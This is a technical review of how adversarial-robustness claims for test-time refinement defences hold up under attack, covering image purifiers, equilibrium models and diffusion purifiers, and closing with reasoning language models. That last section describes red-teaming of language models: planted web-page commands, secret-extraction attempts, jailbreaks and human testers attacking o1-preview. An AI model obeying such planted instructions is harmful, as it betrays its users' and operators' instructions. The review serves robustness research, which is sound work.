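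An attack that uses only the predicted labels avoids this problem. Croce and colleagues used one called RayS, with up to 10,000 queries per image, and accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the layer. Alfarra and colleagues had also tried label-only attacks, but accuracy was 86.0% for both models, close to the 88.0% on clean images, so the attacks had hardly worked on either.

Transferred attacks also did more damage than direct ones in earlier work on repeated image cleaning. *Ensemble Generative Cleaning with Feedback Loops for Defending Adversarial Attacks* (Yuan and He, 2020) describes a network that divides an image into frequency components, sets the small ones to zero and rebuilds the picture several times, combining the results. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD was 88.61% when the attacker had access to the whole cleaning loop and 82.78% when the attacker had no access. Under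 FGSM, the corresponding figures were 88.51% and 79.09%.

The two higher figures therefore overstate the network's robustness. One possible cause is the step that sets small frequency components to zero. Small changes to those components don't affect the step's output, so the gradient with respect to them is zero even where a larger change would affect it.

### Purifiers that keep part of their gain

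The AID-purifier is the method that kept part of its gain on the photographs of house numbers (SVHN). When Croce and colleagues extended the direct attack to 1,000 steps and ten restarts, its accuracy fell from 29.1% to 25.0%, still 14.5 percentage points above f_0. The drop suggests that an even longer attack might reduce accuracy further.

The low starting point makes this result less impressive. Hwang and colleagues' classifier was unusually weak for an adversarially trained network. Ordinary adversarial training can produce an SVHN classifier with more than 40% accuracy under attack and 86% on clean images. Hwang and colleagues also reported that purification raised accuracy on clean SVHN images by 22 points, so some of its benefit probably came from correcting mistakes unrelated to the attack.

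Score-based purification, the method by Yoon and colleagues, kept the largest gain in the case study. It uses a network that estimates the score, the direction in which a small change makes an image more like the training data. If s(x) is that direction and α_i is the step size, the purifier computes

x_0 = x + noise
x_i = x_(i−1) + α_(i−1) s(x_(i−1))

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, about eight times the attacker's budget of 8/255. After ten steps, the classifier labels the cleaned image. The method repeats this process ten times with fresh noise and averages the classifier's probabilities.

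Yoon and colleagues reported 69.71% accuracy under an attack on the complete model that approximated the gradient by treating the purifier as if it left the image unchanged. When Croce and colleagues used the purifier's actual gradients, averaged over 200 random draws, accuracy fell to 33.7%, compared with 0% without refinement.

This is good evidence that refinement makes this classifier harder to fool, since the attack accounted for both the purification and its randomness. The 33.7% may not be the worst case, because the attack ran for only ten steps. Part of it may come from the attacker's uncertainty about the noise, as it does for the diffusion purifiers that use more elaborate versions of this idea. The gain over f_0 is large, but a classifier with adversarial training and no refinement scored 63.0% in the same case study.

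### Rectifying images with low entropy

Most papers on defences from 2025 and 2026 also report high accuracy on transferred examples. Ma and colleagues add two steps to existing purifiers, including the one by Shi and colleagues. They use the entropy of the predicted probabilities, −Σ p_i log p_i, which is low when a classifier is confident. Low entropy usually means a correct answer on clean images, but classifiers are often confident and wrong on attacked ones.

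Their method first changes the image to increase entropy, which makes the classifier less confident in its current label and moves the image towards a decision boundary. It then reduces entropy to make the classifier confident in one label. Both steps also lower the original purifier's auxiliary loss. The cycle repeats until the image looks clean by both measures, or until the auxiliary loss is low and the label has changed.

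These are the results when Ma and colleagues added the method to the purifier by Shi and colleagues:

| Dataset | Refinement | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | Purifier alone | 84.07% | 51.42% | 70.37% | 73.95% |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | With entropy steps | 78.82% | 62.43% | 70.48% | 85.80% |
| TinyImageNet | Purifier alone | 41.97% | 5.69% | 12.89% | 40.29% |
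| TinyImageNet | With entropy steps | 30.90% | 13.35% | 21.10% | 41.03% |

These attacks probably came from the same classifier with purification switched off, judging by the matching FGSM figure. The entropy steps raised accuracy under PGD by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 8 points on TinyImageNet, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 5 and 11 points, respectively.

With the entropy steps, the model is more accurate on images perturbed by C&W than on clean images, by 10 points on TinyImageNet. The stopping rule may be one reason, because it accepts a changed label. That often helps under attack, when the first answer is usually wrong, but it does harm when the first answer is right, which is more likely on a clean image. An attacker who knows about the refinement could try to trigger it while leaving the first answer correct, so that the refinement introduces the error.

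Ma and colleagues also ran two kinds of attack that account for the refinement, and report that their method remains effective. That result needs a demanding test, because their method builds on the purifier that fell from 51.0% to 3.7% once an attack included it.

### ReACT-CLIP and attacks that reveal the label

CLIP is a model that compares images with written descriptions. To classify an image, it converts the image and each possible label into lists of numbers, called features, and chooses the label whose features are closest to the image's. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) refines the image's features without changing CLIP's weights.

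Their method adds random noise to the picture ten times and averages the ten sets of features into an anchor, f_anc. It then moves the original features f towards the anchor and past it:

f_refined = f + 2(f_anc − f)

The method sets the noise level by measuring how far the features move under two test levels of noise. If these distances are d_low and d_high, the noise level is 0.03 + 0.042r, where r = (d_high − d_low)/d_low. Features of strongly attacked images tend to move little under weak noise and much more under stronger noise, so they receive a larger correction. The method leaves the features unchanged if the sum of r and a measure of how much the prediction changes when the picture is slightly altered is below 0.7.

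Malik and colleagues crafted every attack on the same CLIP model without the refinement, so this is a direct example of the transfer test. They compared their method with others, including AOM, an earlier method that uses the same amount of noise for every picture. These are average accuracies over 12 datasets under 10-step PGD:

| Model | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
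|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 66.52% | 3.40% | 0.07% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| AOM | 50.60% | 55.86% | 49.62% | 30.83% | 13.33% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.38% | 58.47% | 61.04% | 59.92% | 59.83% |

ReACT-CLIP's accuracy is 58.47% at the smallest budget, 1/255, and higher at 16/255. Worst-case accuracy can't rise with the budget, because an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 16/255 can also change it by only 1/255. Worst-case accuracy at the larger budgets is therefore at most 58.47%, and the transferred attacks at those budgets did not find the worst perturbations.

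The method's detection rates may explain the flat results. It flagged 93.24% of attacked images for correction at 1/255, and at least 99.76% at 4/255 and above. Larger perturbations crafted on f_0 are easier to detect, so a larger budget also helps the defender. An informed attacker could instead search for perturbations that fool CLIP while keeping the detection score below 0.7, so that the method applies no correction. CLIP alone has only 3.40% accuracy at 1/255, so an attacker with a larger budget could use much of it to keep the detection score low.

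Malik and colleagues defend their choice of attacker by pointing out that anyone can download CLIP, while a user may add a defence the attacker knows nothing about. Their figures are informative for that situation, but they did not test an attacker who knows about the refinement or one who builds a stand-in for it.

They also found that transfer tests can overstate refinement's success because of an effect they call label leakage. Experimenters often attack all the test images, including those the model already misclassifies. PGD needs the true label to compute the gradient, and it moves the image's features away from that label. A refinement that reverses this movement can then move an originally misclassified image into the correct class.

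To test this explanation, they applied the correction used by two earlier CLIP defences to clean images that CLIP had misclassified. Almost none were then classified correctly. When they attacked the same images before correcting them, tens of thousands were classified correctly. With strong correction settings, accuracy under attack reached 85.3% at a budget of 16/255, well above CLIP's 66.5% on clean images. At the published settings of one of these defences, leakage added between 0.5 and 4.5 points.

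Label leakage might also contribute to the C&W results of Ma and colleagues. Malik and colleagues avoid it by attacking only the images that CLIP classifies correctly and leaving the rest unperturbed, so this error doesn't affect the ReACT-CLIP figures above.

### SAFER and attacks on a stream of images

Model adaptation often targets changes in the kind of image a classifier receives, such as from photographs to paintings. Tent, a common method, updates the network's normalisation layers after each batch to make its predictions more confident. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* introduces SAFER, which gives Tent and similar methods protection against attacked images.

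The attacker in its main tests trains a separate model on similar labelled data and crafts perturbations on that surrogate with 20-step PGD at 8/255. These are the results on the four image styles in the PACS dataset when the attacker perturbs every image:

| Model | Paintings | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 12.40% | 22.94% | 59.34% | 55.61% |
| Tent | 4.98% | 35.62% | 40.82% | 29.91% |
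| Tent with SAFER | 71.74% | 79.24% | 90.78% | 76.33% |

Tent made the model less accurate under attack on three of the four styles. Its updates increase the model's confidence in whatever label it currently predicts, and under attack that label is often wrong. Each update also affects later batches, so errors can build up.

SAFER makes four randomly altered copies of each image, each with some smoothing, and compares the features of all five versions. It drops the version whose features match the others least and averages the predictions for the rest, giving more weight to versions whose features match well. Tent then uses this average for its update. The smoothing weakens the perturbation in every copy, so SAFER often drops the original image.

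JPEG compression, a simpler control, achieves most of SAFER's gain. Averaged over the four styles, Tent scored 27.83% under attack, compared with 75.82% when combined with JPEG compression and 79.83% with SAFER. A plain average of SAFER's versions, with no weighting or dropping, scored 76.78%. Smoothing away fine detail therefore provides about 48 of the 52 points, and comparing features adds only a few more.

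The paper also tested a stronger attack on the surrogate, using paintings. Under AutoAttack, SAFER scored 73.31%, compared with 73.10% under PGD in the same set of tests. An attack designed with knowledge of SAFER had a completely different result. It averaged gradients over randomly altered copies of the image, and even one copy per step reduced accuracy to about 13–18%. With eight copies, accuracy was about 6–7%. (The paper gives a starting accuracy of 80–84% for this experiment, which doesn't match the 73.10%, but the discrepancy is small beside the drop.)

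Unlike the transferred attack, the informed attack included the random alterations and targeted the deployed model instead of the surrogate. Attacking the deployed model without the alterations would have separated the effects of these two differences. The informed attack left out Tent's weight updates, so an attacker who included them might reduce accuracy further.

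## Attacking through the refinement steps

Each step of a direct attack on f_k needs the gradient of f_k's loss with respect to the original pixels. That gradient takes a lot of compute and is easy to get wrong, and an attack that follows a wrong gradient makes f_k look more robust than it is.

### What the gradient has to pass through

Suppose refinement applies k steps, s_1 to s_k, and then passes the result to the classifier f_0. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product with one factor for every step:

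∇ₓL = J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ … J_kᵀ ∇L₀

Here ∇L₀ is the gradient of the classifier's loss at the refined image. J_i is the Jacobian of step i, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes.

Long products like this tend to vanish or explode. If every step shrinks the gradient to 0.8 of its size, 50 steps leave about 0.000014 of it. If every step enlarges it by a factor of 1.2, 50 steps multiply it by about 9,100. PGD uses only the sign of each value, so shrinking every value equally doesn't affect the attack until the values round to zero. Uneven shrinking is worse. If one direction shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step and another to 0.8, the ratio of the first to the second grows by a factor of about 360 over 50 steps, regardless of which mattered more to the classifier.

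If refinement removes perturbations, small changes in the pixels should barely change the output of f_k, so its gradient can be tiny even without gradient masking. The size of the gradient therefore cannot show whether adversarial examples remain.

Memory is another obstacle. To compute the Jacobians, software normally stores every activation from every step, so memory use grows with k. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) found that this method ran out of graphics memory after 150 steps of a 1,500-step purifier. They used gradient checkpointing instead. The forward pass keeps only the image after each step and the random noise that the step used. The backward pass recomputes one step at a time, takes its derivative and discards its activations. Graphics memory use then stays constant however many steps there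 are, but the calculation takes about twice as long.

Some steps have no useful derivative. JPEG compression rounds numbers, and the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere. Steps that add random noise have a derivative, but it differs from one run to the next.

### Standard workarounds

The backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner proposed in 2018, deals with steps that have no usable derivative. The attacker runs the real refinement g forwards, then replaces it with a differentiable approximation g′ on the way back:

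∇ₓL ≈ J_g′(x)ᵀ ∇L₀(g(x))

The simplest choice of g′ leaves the image unchanged, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix. The attacker then takes the classifier's gradient at the refined image and applies it to the original one. This differs from a transferred attack, which never runs the refinement. The approximation is reasonable if refinement changes the image only slightly, but Croce and colleagues warn that it can weaken over many refinement steps. An attacker can also train a small network to imitate g and use that network's derivative.

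For random steps, the usual method is EOT. With N random draws, ξ₁ to ξ_N, the averaged gradient is

∇ₓL ≈ (1/N) Σ_i ∇ₓL(f_k(x; ξ_i), y)

If an attack takes 100 steps with 20 draws per step, and the purifier takes 100 steps per draw, the attacker runs 200,000 purification steps for a single image, plus the backward passes.

If the refinement edits the image, the attacker can also take the classifier's gradient at every intermediate image x_j and average the results:

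∇ₓL ≈ (1/k) Σ_j ∇L₀(x_j)

This attack pushes the whole sequence of images towards a wrong label without computing any derivative of the refinement. It broke the self-supervised purifier of Shi and colleagues.

Finally, the attacker can craft the perturbation on a version with fewer steps, f_j, and apply it to f_k, as Croce and colleagues did when they attacked Hedge Defense through 5 of its 20 steps. The shorter chain takes less compute and distorts the gradient less, but f_j is a different model from f_k, so the perturbation has to transfer. The version used to craft it need not be the same kind of purifier. The three-step stand-in of Wang and colleagues also worked against purifiers that take many more steps.

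All of these methods use an approximate gradient, so the experimenter has to test the resulting images on the real f_k, running every refinement step with fresh random draws. An image that fools f_k in this test is a successful attack, however crude the gradient was, but a failure may be due to the approximation.

### When transferred examples do more damage

A working direct attack lowers a model's accuracy at least as much as a transferred one. If f_k is less accurate on examples crafted at a few steps than on examples crafted at all k steps, the attack through all k steps has missed adversarial examples that are known to exist, so its result is not evidence that the model is robust. With CNN-F, for example, attacks on the first pass were more effective than attacks on the whole loop.

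*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested image compression as a defence for ImageNet classifiers. One compressor, Hyperprior, is a neural network that reduces an image to a short code and rebuilds it. With Hyperprior in front, a ResNet-50 classifier was 78.73% accurate on clean images. PGD with a budget of 4/255, using the compressor's gradients, left accuracy at 78.84%. Examples crafted on the classifier alone reduced it to 48.76%, which showed that the attack through the compressor had failed.

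Räber and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the compressor's gradient with random numbers. After 400 attack steps, accuracy was 79.22% with the random numbers and 78.92% with the real gradient, so the real gradient gave the attacker no useful information. BPDA reduced accuracy to 10.94% with the identity approximation and to 0.98% with a trained imitation of the compressor. The transferred examples had revealed the fault but greatly underestimated how far an attack could reduce accuracy.

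A direct attack that beats the transferred one may still be weak, since both can miss the worst perturbations. Croce and colleagues therefore also recommend attacks that use no gradients, such as Square, which makes random changes and keeps those that raise the loss.

### Repeated JPEG compression

In an earlier paper, Räber and colleagues had argued that compressing an image repeatedly makes a classifier more robust. They later tested this by varying the number of JPEG rounds in the attack and in the model separately. To get gradients, they used a smooth approximation of JPEG. These are the accuracies under PGD at a budget of 8/255:

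| Attack crafted through | Tested with 0 rounds | 1 round | 10 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.64% | 71.54% | 69.94% | 69.92% |
| 1 round | – | 5.50% | 7.02% | 7.10% |
| 5 rounds | – | – | 43.20% | 43.56% |
| 10 rounds | – | – | 58.94% | 58.76% |
| 25 rounds | 78.94% | 68.14% | 65.90% | 65.74% |
| 50 rounds | – | – | – | 67.92% |

An attack through all 50 refinement rounds lowered the 50-round model's accuracy by only two points, but an attack through one round lowered it to 7.10%. Accuracy depends almost entirely on how many rounds the attacker included, rather than how many the model used.

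The row for 25 rounds shows how bad the gradient had become. Perturbations crafted through 25 rounds lowered the accuracy of a classifier with no compression by less than two points. They were nearly harmless to every version of the model, so their failure against the 50-round version is not evidence that it is robust.

Accuracy on these examples was only 1.6 points higher after fifty rounds than in the one-round row, which suggests that the additional rounds removed little more of the perturbation.

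An ordinary transfer test from f_0 would have missed most of this. In the paper's main experiments, examples crafted on the classifier alone left a model with one round of JPEG at 60.76% accuracy at the same budget. The first round changes the image considerably, so the attacker has to include it. Later rounds mostly recompress an image that JPEG has already simplified, so including them degrades the gradient without helping the attacker. It is therefore worth crafting attacks at several small values of j as well as at 0 and k.

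### Deep equilibrium models

A deep equilibrium model applies a single layer f repeatedly until its activations z settle at a state z* = f(z*; x), where x is the input, and the classifier computes its prediction from z*. In practice, a numerical solver searches for z*, and an experimenter can stop the solver early and compute a prediction from an intermediate state.

The usual gradient skips the solver's path. It comes from differentiating the equation z* = f(z*; x), which requires solving a second equation for a vector u*:

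u* = (∂f/∂z) u* + ∂L/∂z

Both derivatives are taken at z*. This saves a lot of memory, but the formula holds only if the solver has reached the equilibrium.

In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, Yang, Pang and Liu (2023) trained deep equilibrium models on attacked CIFAR-10 images and found one whose solver did not reach a fixed point. After eight iterations, applying the layer once more still changed the state by over 75% of its size. The model was 78.24% accurate on clean images and 79.97% accurate under 10-step PGD with the usual gradient. This attack was clearly broken, since it made the model more accurate. Attacking with a gradient from unrolling a few steps of the layer reduced accuracy to 37.07%, and the Square attack reduced it to 5.95%.

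In models that did converge, the intermediate states looked much more robust than the final one under standard PGD, because the usual gradient describes only the final state, z*. Yang and colleagues attacked the intermediate states in two ways. One method updates an estimate of u alongside the solver, so that every state z_n has its own gradient. The other starts from z_n, applies the layer a few more times and differentiates through those steps.

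They tried these attacks on two models. The first ran 50 solver iterations and trained with the usual gradient, and the second ran eight and trained with the unrolled one. For each model, the table gives the accuracy of the most robust-looking early state and of the final state at a budget of 8/255:

| Model | Attack aimed at | Early state | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 iterations | No attack | 86.98% | 73.51% |
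| 50 iterations | Final state | 75.25% | 37.77% |
| 50 iterations | Intermediate state | 12.44% | 70.52% |
| 8 iterations | No attack | 79.57% | 78.03% |
| 8 iterations | Final state | 51.90% | 42.67% |
| 8 iterations | Intermediate state | 29.38% | 62.24% |

Accuracy at the early state of the 50-iteration model fell from 75.25% to 12.44% when the attack used a gradient that applied to that state. Stopping early had looked like a defence only because the previous attack targeted a later step.

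Transfer also failed from early steps to late ones, the direction used in the ordinary transfer test. The perturbations that removed nearly all of the early state's accuracy lowered the final state's accuracy by only three points. An attack aimed at the final state reduced its accuracy to 37.77%, so the small drop doesn't show, as it normally might, that the remaining solver steps correct the attack. The two states have different adversarial examples, even though their weights are identical.

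Yang and colleagues chose the intermediate attack that most damaged the early state, but another might have transferred better. In the eight-iteration model, gradients from later states increasingly damaged the final answer. Each state was most vulnerable to the gradient that the first method computed from that same state. We would expect this if the adversarial directions turn gradually during refinement.

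The models' training on attacked images probably helped to separate the two sets of examples. In a model trained only on clean images, standard PGD on the final state reduced the accuracy of every state from the second onwards to zero.

Averaging all the states was the most robust option, and it left the two models with 39.18% and 47.12% accuracy under the strongest attack tried on each. A conventional ResNet-18 of similar size scores 53.58% under 10-step PGD, so there is little sign that settling to an equilibrium corrects perturbations.

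### Networks trained with equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation is a training method for networks whose layers send signals in both directions until their activity settles. Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024), in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?*, tested such networks on CIFAR-10 without training them on attacks. At every timestep, the activity s follows the gradient of an energy function Φ:

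s_(t+1) = ∂Φ/∂s_t

The experimenter can read a prediction at any timestep. In the four-layer network, accuracy stayed at chance (10%) for the first three timesteps because the signal from the image had not yet reached the last layer. The network therefore has no useful f_0, and the earliest sensible source for a transfer test is a few timesteps later.

Mansingh and colleagues ran PGD on the network's predictions at different timesteps. The attack's success levelled off at about 70 timesteps, when the network had settled. They argue that the attacker gains nothing by going further because the gradient has also stopped changing. If ŷ_t is the output at timestep t, the gradient has two factors:

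∇ₓL = (∂L/∂ŷ_t)(∂ŷ_t/∂x)

Once ŷ_t is constant, so is the first factor. Their argument leaves out the second factor, which they say may be difficult to evaluate. That factor passes through every timestep, so any problems caused by a long chain would arise there.

The levelling off is still mildly reassuring, because attacks on repeated JPEG became weaker as the chain grew longer, whereas here they stayed about as strong. But after the network settles, running it for longer gives the same classifier, so the curve would also be flat if PGD had stalled at an early point. A transfer test could help check this. If PGD has not stalled, examples crafted at 20 or 30 timesteps should do no more damage to the settled network than examples crafted at 70.

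The network's accuracy averaged 58% over four kinds of attack and all the strengths tested, compared with 43% for an ordinary convolutional network and 60–61% for two networks trained on attacks. The average includes weak attacks with small budgets, so it is far from a worst-case figure. One of the four attacks was Square, which doesn't use gradients and so gives some protection against gradient masking.

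### Diffusion purifiers

Diffusion purifiers take many small denoising steps, so computing their gradients takes a lot of time and memory. Nie and colleagues (2022), who introduced DiffPure, reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. To save memory, they used the adjoint method, which approximates the gradient by solving a second differential equation.

Later researchers tried to improve on that gradient. DiffAttack, by Kang and colleagues, processes the chain in segments and adds a loss that pushes the intermediate images off course. Lee and Kim used a surrogate process with fewer denoising steps. Du and colleagues computed the exact gradient through all 100 steps with checkpointing and averaged it over 20 random draws. They also re-ran the earlier attacks and scored the saved images by averaging the classifier's output over 50 runs of the purifier:

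| How the attacker obtained the gradient | Accuracy in the original paper | Accuracy when Du and colleagues re-ran it |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA with the identity | – | 86.08% |
| Adjoint method | 70.64% | 91.67% |
| DiffAttack | 46.88% | 61.57% |
| Surrogate process | – | 50.59% |
| Exact gradient | – | 41.76% |

The exact gradient lowered accuracy more than the surrogate did, and in fewer steps, as a working direct attack should. The comparison is slightly uneven because the setup for the surrogate process was less accurate on clean images (87.06%, compared with 93.33%). From those starting points, the surrogate attack lowered accuracy by 36 percentage points and the exact gradient by 52.

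The earlier attacks look weaker in the right-hand column partly because of how Du and colleagues counted successes. A random purifier sometimes causes an image to be misclassified by chance. An attack that checks the label after each step and stops at the first error has many chances to hit such an error, and the same image may be classified correctly on the next run. Du and colleagues argue that this overstates the attacker's success, so they kept the finished images and tested them separately.

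The number of purification runs used for scoring has a large effect on the comparison with DiffAttack. When they scored their own attack with a single purification per image, using APGD, accuracy was 45.69%, barely below the 46.88% originally reported for DiffAttack. Their attack has a clear advantage only when both are scored on the same 50-run average, where accuracy, again with APGD, is 42.75% under their attack and 61.57% under DiffAttack. That average is also a different model from the one that purifies once, and using it in practice would take 50 times as much computation.

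The number of purification runs also affects reliability. In three trials on the same 60 images, accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% with one run and from 55.00% to 58.33% with 50 runs.

Du and colleagues found similar drops in other tests. A purifier with discrete denoising steps kept 76.47% accuracy under BPDA but 35.48% under the exact gradient. On 100 ImageNet photographs at a budget of 4/255, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 fell to 22%, compared with the 40.93% its designers reported. Diffusion purifiers kept more accuracy against perturbations with a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, where the CIFAR-10 version of DiffPure kept 77.65%.

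Approximate gradients had therefore exaggerated the purifiers' robustness, but accuracy was still 41.76% under attack with the exact gradient. That figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Some of it may come from the attacker's uncertainty, as in the experiments of Yuezhang and Wei, because the attacker did not know the random draw in advance.

Tighter bounds are hard to obtain because the attacks require so much computation. The exact attack took 18 minutes per image on CIFAR-10, compared with four for the surrogate process. When Räber and colleagues attacked a diffusion purifier on ImageNet, one high-end graphics processor could handle only 16 images a day. They used gradients through a nine-step version of the purifier and started with 64 correctly classified images. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the last 50 attack steps, but only 14.1% of the images were classified correctly at every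 step.

They also tried BPDA with a network trained to imitate the purifier, the method that had broken Hyperprior. It failed, with accuracy at 69% under attack and 68% without it. The purifier's output varies so much between runs that the network probably could not imitate it. A workaround that succeeds against one refinement method can therefore make another look more robust than it is.

### Energy-based purifiers

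An energy-based purifier uses a network U that gives low values, or energies, to natural-looking images. It moves the image towards lower energy while adding noise:

x_(i+1) = x_i − (η²/2) ∇U(x_i) + η z_i

Here η is the step size and z_i is fresh random noise. Hill and colleagues (2021) ran 1,500 such steps and reported 54.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack that combined BPDA with EOT at a budget of 8/255.

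An exact gradient would not have helped against their network. The Jacobian of one step is

J = I − (η²/2) ∇²U

where ∇²U contains the second derivatives of the energy. Their network used leaky ReLU units, which pass on positive values and scale down negative ones. A network built this way is made of flat pieces, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Every Jacobian is then the identity, and so is the product of all 1,500. The exact gradient is identical to BPDA with the identity approximation, although the real purifier does bend the image's path whenever it crosses from one piece to another.

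Du and colleagues therefore trained a new version with smooth units, whose second derivatives are not zero. Its accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA, similar to the original's, but fell to 6.08% under the exact gradient.

The fair comparison is between 49.80% and 6.08%, because both come from the same network. The original purifier may be just as fragile, since it behaves similarly under BPDA, but the 6.08% result does not establish that. A transfer test could check this by crafting perturbations on the smooth version, where the gradients work, and running them on the original.

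### Compression that redraws detail

Some refinement methods remain harder to attack even after several serious attempts. Räber and colleagues found this with high-realism compressors. These replace discarded detail with invented but plausible texture, such as new leaves on a tree, where an ordinary compressor would leave blur or other artefacts.

They compared the two kinds on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Hyperprior and HiFiC are related compressors, of which HiFiC is the more realistic. CRDR has a setting for realism, so the same network can produce both kinds of image. These are the accuracies at a budget of 4/255:

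| Compressor | No attack | Attack on the classifier alone | Compressor's own gradient | BPDA, identity | BPDA, trained imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 48.76% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 59.52% | 11.83% | 44.65% | 24.04% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.92% | 16.30% | 39.36% | 28.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 59.80% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |

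The high-realism model in each pair was harder to break. Räber and colleagues suggest that realistic images stay close to the classifier's training data, and that the invented texture covers up the perturbation.

The paper gives several reasons to think that gradient masking is not the cause. With CRDR, the compressor's own gradient did more damage than either form of BPDA, the opposite of what happened with Hyperprior. With 400 attack steps and a budget of 16/255, accuracy at high realism fell to 1.30%, so the gradient was still useful to the attack. The standard deviation of the loss around attacked images was 0.32 at high realism and 0.33 at low realism, so the extra texture had not made the loss rougher.

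These arguments show that the gradients are useful, though not that they find the worst perturbations. The loss was about six times as variable with either setting as it was for the classifier alone (0.05). And the figures in the table come from only ten PGD steps for the compressor's own gradient. On a subset of 5,000 images, longer attacks did much more damage:

| PGD steps at 4/255 | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
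|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

The high-realism model is still more robust than the low-realism model when the attack goes through the refinement steps. Better accuracy on clean images doesn't fully explain this, because the high-realism model kept 31% of its clean accuracy after 400 steps and the low-realism model kept 17%. But the high-realism model's accuracy under this attack was 19.22%, about a third of its 59.80% accuracy on transferred examples.

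Another experiment in the paper suggests some masking. Räber and colleagues attacked high-realism CRDR with gradients computed at other realism settings. At a budget of 8/255, gradients from its own setting reduced accuracy to 24.32%, while gradients from a much lower setting reduced it to 21.18%. The low-realism model was most vulnerable to gradients from its own setting. A perturbation crafted on a different version should not be more effective than one crafted on the model itself, so the high-realism gradients seem slightly misleading. The effect is about three percentage points, too small to explain the gap between the two models.

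Masking also returned when Räber and colleagues ran CRDR several times in a row. Attacks through fewer rounds did more damage than attacks through the full number, as with JPEG, and they acknowledge that some masking remains. They did not test diffusion-based compressors, which produce the most realistic images, because of the computation required.

The benefit disappeared when the classifier was already robust. Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of 11 leading ImageNet classifiers, and at 4/255 it lowered each one's accuracy under attack by 3.9 to 6.0 points.

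## Language models given more time to reason

A language model refines its answer by writing out its reasoning, so k is the number of reasoning tokens (words or parts of words) it writes.

An image purifier has only the attacked image to work from. A language model usually also has instructions that the attacker can't change, such as a rule to ignore commands on web pages, and it can refer back to them at any point in its reasoning. The attacker's text stays in the input while the model reasons, and the model resists the attack by not acting on that text rather than by removing it.

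Text has no natural equivalent of ε, so experimenters often let the attacker write anything within a set part of the prompt. They also judge success by the model's behaviour rather than by a class label. It is easy to check whether a model has output a chosen word or revealed a password, but people often disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

### Where the attacks came from

Most of the evidence comes from three studies. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without training them on the attacks. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) ran similar tests on 12 smaller open models. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) attacked models that read images as well as text, and proposed that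 extra computation helps more when the model is already robust.

These are their main experiments:

| Models | Attack | When the attacker made it | Transfer test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, o1-mini | Misleading examples, planted web text, known jailbreaks | In advance | No |
| o1-preview, o1-mini | Prompts from an automated attacker | Anew at each level of reasoning | No |
| o1-preview | Prompts from human testers | At one level, then tried at the others | Partly |
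| 12 open models | Three public datasets | In advance | No |
| o1-v and six other vision-language models | Altered photographs | In advance, on other models | No |
| Three vision-language models | PGD on the image | Anew for each length of prompt | No |

(Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's rules.)

An attack fixed in advance shows whether longer reasoning helps on those inputs. It wasn't designed to fool f_0, so its failure on f_k is even weaker evidence than a failed transfer from f_0. Creating a new attack at each level measures how hard f_k is to fool, but not whether f_k corrects the inputs that fooled f_0.

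### Attacks fixed in advance

Zaremba and colleagues gave the o1 models arithmetic and harder mathematics problems, along with a marked passage that the models had to ignore. The attacker filled this passage with examples of a chosen wrong answer, such as the correct answer plus one. Longer attacks worked better, but at any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. When the researchers planted commands in a web page, more reasoning also reduced the attacks' success rate to zero in most settings.

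The decline was not always steady. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, a little extra reasoning made the attack more successful. Zaremba and colleagues think the model initially had too little computation to follow the attacker's pattern. A low attack success rate at f_0 can therefore reflect the model's inability to do what the attacker wants.

Wu and colleagues varied the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, and enforced it by cutting the reasoning off or prompting the model to continue. With more reasoning, the model QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring about 75%, and from resisting about 60% of attempts to extract a secret to resisting about 80%. Extra reasoning made little difference on plainly harmful requests, of which Qwen3-8B refused around 70% at every length.

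The prompts in the first two tests included explicit instructions about what to ignore or keep secret, so longer reasoning gave the model more opportunity to apply them. But the attacks were weak. In one example, the planted instruction was a harmless question at the end of a paragraph about accounting law. The low starting points may also exaggerate the gain, because a model trained to reason at length may perform badly when cut off after 100 tokens.

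### Attacks moved between levels of reasoning

The closest that Zaremba and colleagues came to a transfer test was an exercise with 40 human testers. The testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced, and collected 20 successful prompts at each. Zaremba and colleagues then tried every prompt at the four other levels:

| Level of reasoning | Success of 80 prompts from other levels | Average attempts per successful attack |
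|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

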